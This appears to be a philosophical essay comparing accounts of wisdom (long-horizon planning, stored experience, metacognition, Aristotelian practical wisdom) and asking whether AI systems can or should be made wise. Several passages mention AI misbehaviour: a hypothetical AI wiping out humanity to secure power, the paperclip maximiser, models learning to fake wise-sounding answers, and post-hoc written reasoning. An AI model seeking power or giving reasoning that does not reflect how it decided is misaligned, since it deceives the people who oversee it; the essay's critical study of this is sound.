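Keeping options open is often a robust choice. Suppose the worker cares about the next ten years and doesn't know whether job B's payments will ever start. She will find out in a year and can still move to B then. If she does, she earns 2 in the first year, nothing for the next three, and 5 a year for the remaining six.

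| Choice | If B's payments start | If they never start |
|---|---|---|
| A for ten years | 20 | 20 |
| B at once | 35 | 0 |
| A for a year, then decide | 32 | 20 |

Waiting is never worse than committing to A, and it leaves her at most 3 worse off than the best choice in either future. Taking B at once could leave her 20 worse off. She doesn't need a precise forecast to prefer waiting, because it has the higher expected value unless the chance that B will turn out well is above 87 per cent. She does have to plan to replan, since her plan today covers one year and leaves the rest for later, like the partial plans Bratman describes.

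Robustness may not avoid probabilities altogether. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measuring how many futures a policy does well in amounts to giving those futures probabilities, although they think this objection may be answerable. The analysts also have to think of the relevant futures. Waiting helps the worker only because she will soon learn something useful and B will still be available. Someone deciding about bednets can't wait two centuries to see how population growth turns out.

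### A cruel plan and a quick judgment

Suppose a ruler wants to wipe out a minority's language and religion. He knows that sudden persecution would cause a revolt, so he spreads the work over forty years, closing a few schools at a time. He chooses measures that will succeed under many possible successors, keeps alternatives ready, and revises his plan as circumstances change. He plans very well over a long horizon, but few people would call him wise.

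Goertzel's suggestion handles some cases like this, because it requires goals that extend beyond the self. But a cruel goal can also be broad, and the ruler may believe he is acting for his nation or for all humanity. The competition's definition excludes him only if his aim counts as a large-scale error. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it hadn't. That system made an error by its own later standards, but the ruler may never regret anything. To call him unwise, we have to judge his goal, since planning further ahead would only make him more dangerous.

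Wisdom can also appear in decisions that take only minutes. In the biblical story, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. King Solomon proposes cutting the child in half, and one woman offers to give it up so that it can live, which shows him that she is the mother. The essay *Wisdom* attributes his success to sensing what was good and understanding what was true, and notes that his proposal would have been terrible if he had carried it out. He had to predict how two people would react in the next few moments.

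The child's whole life depended on the judgment, so a defender of the long horizon can reply that the evaluation horizon was long. But an act can be wise even when its evaluation horizon is short. Suppose a guest at dinner makes a joke that humiliates another guest, and the host quickly turns the conversation to something the second guest is proud of. Everyone may have forgotten the incident by the next morning, so almost all the benefit falls within the evening. The host still acted wisely, and would not have done better by considering the next ten years.

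A longer horizon still helps a wise person, because some benefits come too late for a short plan to count them. Job B looks worthless to someone who counts only three years, just as fetching the key looked worthless to a robot that planned only two steps ahead. But Solomon and the host needed to understand the people in front of them, and the ruler needed a better goal. In other accounts of wisdom, the missing element is experience, self-monitoring or the choice of goals.

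## Could wisdom lie in experience, self-monitoring or the choice of goals?

Manioc, also called cassava, is a root that can slowly poison people with cyanide. Some South American peoples prepare it by a long, tedious method, and if you asked them why, they might say only that they have always done it that way. Suppose a sceptical cook tries just boiling it. The food tastes fine, nobody falls ill, and she teaches her friends the quicker method. Twenty years later they become seriously ill, and nobody connects the illness with the change in cooking. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this example well known in *The Secrets of Our Success*.

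The cook planned by predicting the results of two methods, running a trial, and choosing the faster method. Her neighbours did better without comparing anything. If there was wisdom in what they did, it didn't come from anyone's forecast.

The manioc tradition can be compared with two other cases. In the first, a ruler plans over forty years to wipe out a minority's language and religion. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in a journal in 2026) gives the second as an example of wisdom. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. An account of wisdom should be able to explain why most people would find something wise in the manioc tradition and in Daphne's question, but not in the ruler's plan.

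### Wisdom as stored experience

Rudolf Laine won the top prize in the essay competition for which Cotton-Barratt wrote his definition of wisdom. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) summarises his view that much wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, which reuses the results of past problem-solving, rather than from searching through options on the spot. In this view, a wise person is good at using the results of earlier optimisation.

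Nobody need have worked out that optimisation. If families who took shortcuts with manioc tended to sicken, and people copied the habits of families who did well, the long method could spread without anyone knowing about cyanide. Another of Henrich's examples comes from Tierra del Fuego, where making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and six materials. No single person invented that method, or probably could have.

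Laine also explains why experience should matter most for large decisions. Anyone planning something big has to ignore most possible plans, and knowing which ones to ignore usually comes from experience, much as AlphaZero's search uses its network to pick which moves to try. A general can also plan in terms of fronts and alliances instead of individual soldiers, but only if she knows how fronts and alliances tend to behave, and she learns much of that from past wars.

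Stored results can go out of date. If farmers switched to a variety of manioc without the poison, the long method would waste hours of work a day, and they could not learn from the tradition that it was no longer needed. Laine therefore expects stored experience to matter less when the world changes quickly, though he doubts it could ever stop mattering.

David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, raised a more serious problem. Following inherited practices is sometimes wise and sometimes foolish, but it involves stored optimisation equally in both cases. Some customs survive because they spread easily, not because they help anyone. Manley argued that the difference depends on whether people have good reasons for trusting a practice, and judging those reasons takes the deliberate thinking that Laine distinguishes from stored optimisation. He also asked why an early language model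 like GPT-1, which consists almost entirely of stored optimisation, isn't wise.

Laine has a partial answer. Someone who has seen traditions turn out well many times, and has never seen anyone gain by dropping one, has ordinary inductive evidence for keeping them. That is a good reason even if she knows no philosophy of induction. This seems right, but it means accepting part of Manley's point, because the villager is now wise only if her trust rests on a track record, and a neighbour who follows the same recipe may do so out of superstition.

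Daphne only partly fits the account. She draws on a colleague's experience, but first she has to recognise that her own, much larger experience isn't enough for this patient. The account would let the ruler count as wise, because he could study centuries of persecutions to learn which measures provoke revolts. Laine accepts this consequence. He uses "wise" for a mental ability that, like intelligence, people can misuse.

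### Knowing when to doubt a plan

Johnson and colleagues start with the problems that call for wisdom. A textbook problem has a right answer and comes with the information needed to find it, but problems in life often lack both. Someone may have to choose between values she can't put on one scale, such as money and a friendship, or decide whether to have a child when becoming a parent will change what she wants. She may not be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Johnson and colleagues call such problems intractable and think people handle them with two kinds of strategy.

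*Object-level strategies* are ways of working out what to do. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal methods such as the risk scores that doctors use. These strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are opposite pieces of advice, each good in different situations. People use *metacognitive strategies*, which involve thinking about their own thinking, to manage object-level ones. They use them to get the information that a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result makes sense. For example, a mother who usually tells her quarrelling children to compromise should question that advice if one of them is taking advantage of the other.

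Daphne goes through several steps of this kind. She notices that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms, looks for someone who might, considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case, and finally adopts his view.

None of these steps makes her plan any longer. Suppose she is choosing between two treatments, and one in five patients like hers reacts badly to the first:

| | Works if the patient doesn't react | Works if the patient reacts | Average |
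|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Treatment B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On her own, Daphne should choose A, which works 72 per cent of the time. If her colleague knows whether this patient reacts, Daphne can choose A for a patient who doesn't and B for one who does, and the chance of success rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. Using only what she already knew to predict each treatment's effects ten years further ahead wouldn't have told her whether the patient reacts.

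A defender of the simulate-and-select definition can object that this is still planning, because "ask the colleague" is an action, and the calculation predicts its result and compares it with the alternative. The objection succeeds in this example, where Daphne knows that one patient in five reacts badly. But in the original story she doesn't understand the symptoms, so she has no such figure to use. Something also has to make her consider asking, since a planner that generates only treatments as options would never compare them with asking a colleague. Self-monitoring can therefore govern planning by prompting a better list of options or a better model, even where nobody can calculate how much the improvement is worth.

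The account handles the manioc case reasonably well. A cook who monitored her own reasoning would notice that a trial of a few weeks can't detect a harm that takes twenty years to appear. Johnson and colleagues also count traditions and deference to elders among the useful object-level strategies, but they don't think having such strategies is enough to make someone wise. A villager who followed the recipe and never questioned anything would therefore be following a wise custom without being wise.

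Philosophers have long doubted that knowing one's limits is enough to make someone wise. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that no one is wiser than Socrates, who finds that other people claim to know things they don't. The story could suggest that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) points out that many people who believe they aren't wise are right. A wise person may also need some confidence in her own wisdom, since other people come to her for advice.

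Johnson and colleagues avoid this objection because humility is only one of their strategies, but the ruler is a harder problem. He could know the limits of his knowledge, imagine how his plan might fail, and defer to a local governor who understands the province better. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for others, and suggest that serving the common good may often be the most effective course even for a selfish person, especially if he deals with the same people repeatedly or has a reputation to protect. That gives the ruler little reason to stop, because persecuting a minority may improve his reputation with everyone else. Their strategies also include "viewpoint balancing", or recognising and integrating different interests. If this requires giving the minority's interests real weight, the ruler fails, but because of his values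 rather than his self-monitoring.

### Predicting what a rule of thumb leads to

Someone with an early appointment is reading in bed at one in the morning. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes, and losing that much sleep will hardly matter, so she reads on. She reasons the same way after every chapter until 6:40. By then she has made about 23 decisions, each defensible, and has not slept.

Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, uses this example to argue that wisdom is a prediction about one's own way of deciding. A week later, the reader again expects the next chapter to be harmless, but this time she asks what happens to people who trust that expectation, and she turns off the light.

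Ruthenis writes an ordinary rule for planning as $Y \to X$. It starts from a result $Y$ that someone wants and gives an action $X$ that should cause it. Wisdom then has the form

$$(Y \to X) \to Y.$$

It predicts what results a rule will actually produce. In reinforcement learning terms, this is close to evaluating a policy instead of a single action. The important difference is that the planner must also predict her own mind. The reader who read until 6:40 had only adopted the rule "just one more chapter", and she needed to know what a person like her would do with it.

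The same question applies when a decision changes the person who will make the next one. Ruthenis imagines a pacifist who is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, where each pill makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. He plans to stop after ten pills and give the money to charity. But when he decides whether to take an eleventh, he will be 10 per cent more willing to kill and may see no harm in going to 20. At 20 he may accept 40. The pacifist's first forecast was wrong because he assumed he would still have his original values when he made the later decisions.

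Ruthenis thinks that people store most of their wisdom as common sense, social norms and hunches, because applying a rule takes less effort than tracing its results. Someone may avoid cheating without considering what happens to cheats. In principle, though, a sufficiently good reasoner could derive the same conclusions from knowledge of the world, with no practical experience. Manley preferred this account to Laine's because it explains why some stored habits aren't wise and why some wise judgments don't come from habit.

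It also lets the cook respect the tradition without understanding it. Her rule is to drop any custom that nobody can explain if a short trial shows no harm. Suppose the quick method saves her an hour a day for twenty years, or about 300 full days. If the custom protects against an illness that would take ten years of healthy life from her, she loses about 3,650 days by dropping it. She should therefore switch only if the chance of a hidden danger is below about 8 per cent. Even if she has never heard of cyanide, she can think that more than one in twelve old and laborious food customs might serve a purpose.

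Daphne's case is similar. "Trust your own judgment" is usually an excellent rule for a world-class cardiologist, but it fails when the patient's history matters and she doesn't know it.

The formula doesn't specify how far up the predictions should go. Ruthenis notes that people can overuse this kind of caution. "If the idea were any good, someone would have done it already" is often sensible, but a person who always followed it would never start anything new. Knowing when to ignore it takes a judgment about the rule for judging rules, and that judgment may need checking too, so at some point a person must act on a judgment she hasn't checked. Manley objected that Ruthenis had described one characteristic thing wise people do, not wisdom as a whole. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, found many of the essay's claims interesting but stated more than argued for.

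If the ruler asks what usually happens to rulers who persecute people slowly and finds that they usually succeed, this account gives no further reason to object to him. Ruthenis draws a similar conclusion about a highly capable AI system whose owner tells it to earn as much money as possible by any means. The system would carry out the order wisely, in Ruthenis's sense, but it would have no reason to ask whether a wiser owner would have given a different order unless someone had designed it to ask.

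### Seeing which ends are worth having

Aristotle's *practical wisdom*, or *phronesis*, is the ability to deliberate well about "what sorts of thing conduce to the good life in general", not just about one part of life, such as health or strength. A trainer can work out how an athlete should get stronger without asking whether strength is worth the sacrifices, but practical wisdom includes that question. Aristotle used a separate word, *cleverness*, for skill at reaching any given goal. He thought this skill admirable or wicked depending on the goal.

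The simulate-and-select definition describes something much closer to cleverness than to wisdom. Its evaluator $V$ scores predicted futures, but the definition doesn't say where $V$ comes from or whether it is any good. The philosopher Robert Nozick's description of what a wise person knows, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with the most important goals and values in life. It also includes knowing when one has achieved a goal sufficiently, which could have helped the father who kept accepting promotions for his children's sake and hardly saw them. Nozick also includes knowing when to take a long-term view, which implies that choosing the right horizon takes wisdom.

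People also use practical wisdom to settle conflicts between good ends. *Practical wisdom in medicine* gives the example of a physician who suspects that a close colleague has come to work drunk. She could report him immediately or first talk to him privately and try to get him to change. Honesty, loyalty and concern for the patients all bear on the choice, and no rule ranks them for every case. She can't choose wisely unless she cares about them, which is why modern followers of Aristotle say practical wisdom can't be expressed without the moral virtues.

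This is the only one of the four accounts that excludes the ruler for the right reason. He is unwise because he is pursuing something he ought to abhor, not because he lacks experience or self-knowledge. The account also helps explain why Daphne asks her junior colleague, which is that she cares more about the patient's health than about looking like the expert. A cardiologist who cared mostly about her reputation might know that a junior colleague was better informed and still not ask him.

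The manioc case fits Aristotelian views of wisdom less well. Some philosophers hold that wisdom requires understanding how to live, which a person can't get just by taking someone's word for it. By that standard, villagers who follow the recipe because their parents did have a valuable custom but not wisdom. That may be right, but it means that people can avoid a disastrous mistake for generations without anyone being wise.

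The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. His best-known illustration, which Johnson and colleagues retell, is an AI system that converts the Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in its way. Although the thesis seems to conflict with Aristotle's view, he could accept it if "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals, since he already thought that clever people could be wicked. The thesis then implies only that wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, doesn't automatically come with better planning.

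The two views do conflict if someone thinks that enough clear reasoning would reveal which ends are worth having, and that anyone who saw this would want to pursue them. The ruler tests both claims. He might reason perfectly and never find that cruelty is wrong, because reasoning alone can't show it. Or he might see that it is wrong and be cruel anyway. People have argued about both possibilities for centuries, and a better theory of planning wouldn't settle the debate.

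Simulation can still help with choosing ends. A student who wants to be a chief executive might imagine an ordinary week in the job and discover that she wouldn't like it. She can compare two goals this way, by predicting the lives they would bring, but she needs a standard for judging those lives. If she chose that standard by imagining its results, she would need another standard to judge those results. At some point a planner has to use a standard that didn't come from planning. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius suggests that wise people live lives they could sincerely endorse on reflection. This test excludes the father, who would probably be dismayed if he stopped to think, but it may not exclude the ruler, who might reflect for years and still endorse every school he closed.

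This also leads to the best objection to Aristotle's account. To say who is wise, we have to say which ends are good, and people disagree about that. The other three accounts might let us identify wisdom without first deciding which ends are good.

### The psychology of wisdom

Psychologists have tried to study wisdom without settling ethics first, and their models draw on several of these ideas. Johnson and colleagues describe three such models. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, combining knowledge, for example about human nature, with sensitivity to context, differing values and uncertainty. The MORE Life Experience Model focuses on the psychological resources that help people learn from experience, such as openness to other perspectives. In Balance Theory, wise people use their abilities for the common good by balancing their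 own interests against those of others and the short term against the long term. Planning over a long horizon is therefore only one part of one of the three models.

Researchers who follow Aristotle complain that psychologists developed such measures without a guiding theory. *A multifunction approach to assessing Aristotelian phronesis* tests a model in which practical wisdom has four functions. Roughly, these are noticing which virtues a situation calls for, deciding what to do when they conflict, connecting the decision to an overall idea of a good life, and keeping one's emotions in line with that decision. In *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) developed a shorter test on nationally representative samples from Britain and the United States. They found ten distinct components instead of four, and people's scores were stable over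 two months.

Stable scores show that a test measures something, but it may not be wisdom, since someone who knows which answers sound wise could give them both times. *Wisdom in the digital age* reports that some critics doubt whether practical wisdom is a single thing. One of them, the psychologist Daniel Lapsley, doubts that one measure could capture it. He also warns that seeing oneself as a moral person, which models of practical wisdom treat as purely good, often has a dark side. The ruler might well see himself that way. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objects more generally that wisdom is an ideal, and that studying how people behave can't by itself tell us what that ideal is.

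### Measuring wisdom in AI systems

Wisdom is also difficult to test in a machine. Johnson and colleagues point out that a test would have to describe each situation in as much detail as a real one and judge the reasoning as well as the answer. They suggest starting from tests for people, in which participants reflect on a social dilemma and raters score their reflections. Researchers would write new versions, so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the originals in training, and add dilemmas that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an arguably unethical request.

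Existing tests of machine metacognition mostly measure only whether a model's confidence is *calibrated*. If a calibrated model assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Daphne needs to be calibrated, but she also needs to know whom to ask and whether that person's experience applies to her patient.

Several papers test single traits close to wisdom. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates the humility of language-model agents when their sources of knowledge conflict, separately from their accuracy. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) compares how far chatbots recognise that many values are legitimate. ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the least pluralistic of those tested.

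*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares language models' judgments with a result that matters outside the test, how much students learn. Combining the judgments of several models made the mismatch with learning worse, even when the models had to agree unanimously. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error, and different models tended to err in the same way, which suggests that much of the problem comes from their shared training. A model that consults another may therefore not benefit as Daphne did from her colleague, who was useful because he knew something she didn't.

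These studies test parts of wisdom, and a model could do well on each part without being wise. Training makes this problem worse, because a model rewarded for giving the answers a wise person would give may learn to produce them for other reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. That would help, although a model might learn to describe a good strategy that it didn't use.

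### Should anyone make AI systems wise?

Johnson and colleagues think so, and propose teaching AI systems good ways of reasoning instead of particular values, because people disagree about which values a system should have and today's values may turn out to be wrong. One example is a bias towards doing nothing when an action might be harmful by one of several conflicting standards. The system would also need to find out what those standards are and avoid being overconfident about them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar case for language-model agents, attributing their problems to ungoverned reasoning rather than a lack of intelligence. It recommends that agents remember why their earlier reasoning failed, consider people other than the user, and check whether they can undo an action before they delete or publish anything.

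These would be useful habits, but they don't settle disagreements about values. Someone has to decide which standards the system uses when it checks for possible harm, and people may also disagree about what good reasoning is. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise machines would be cooperative, since people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. That correlation may not hold for machines, because self-monitoring in people usually develops alongside sympathy and a need to live with others, and an AI system could monitor itself without having either. Johnson and colleagues admit that machine wisdom might differ greatly from ours, but they think trying to build it is better than making systems more capable without it.

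Oscar Delaney argues for the opposite conclusion in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a runner-up in the same competition as Laine's essays. He thinks the competition's definition, planning that avoids large-scale errors, fits generals and logistics experts better than sages. He defines wisdom instead as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". He likens wisdom to the network that suggests moves at a glance in AlphaGo, the Go program before AlphaZero, and being smart to AlphaGo's tree search.

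People often struggle to justify their intuitions, and the reasons they give are often ones they thought of afterwards. Delaney worries about a period when AI systems have better intuitions than people but haven't yet earned blind trust. Their advice might be excellent or might serve some other aim, and nobody could tell which, because it would come without an argument to check. He would rather have an AI like the philosopher Peter Singer, who draws out the implications of shared moral intuitions step by step, than one like the Dalai Lama, whose insights are harder to verify. People would keep supplying the intuitions themselves, at least until they had good grounds to trust the AI's.

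Much of this depends on Delaney's definition, and he concedes that he may be changing the criteria. On Johnson and colleagues' account, a wise system should be *easier* to understand, because explaining a decision takes metacognition. But Delaney's objection applies to Laine's account, which is why Manley recommended reading the two essays together. Suppose an AI system tells the cook to keep to the long method but can't explain why. Generations of people have stayed healthy while following the tradition, but the system's advice has no such record, and if the harm takes twenty years to appear, she can't wait for one.

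Delaney's alternative, careful written reasoning, is only worth checking if it produced the decision, and language models have sometimes written arguments for answers they had already chosen. He therefore asks for systems that always report truthfully what they represent internally. Otherwise, a step-by-step argument could be more persuasive than an intuition but just as hard to trust.
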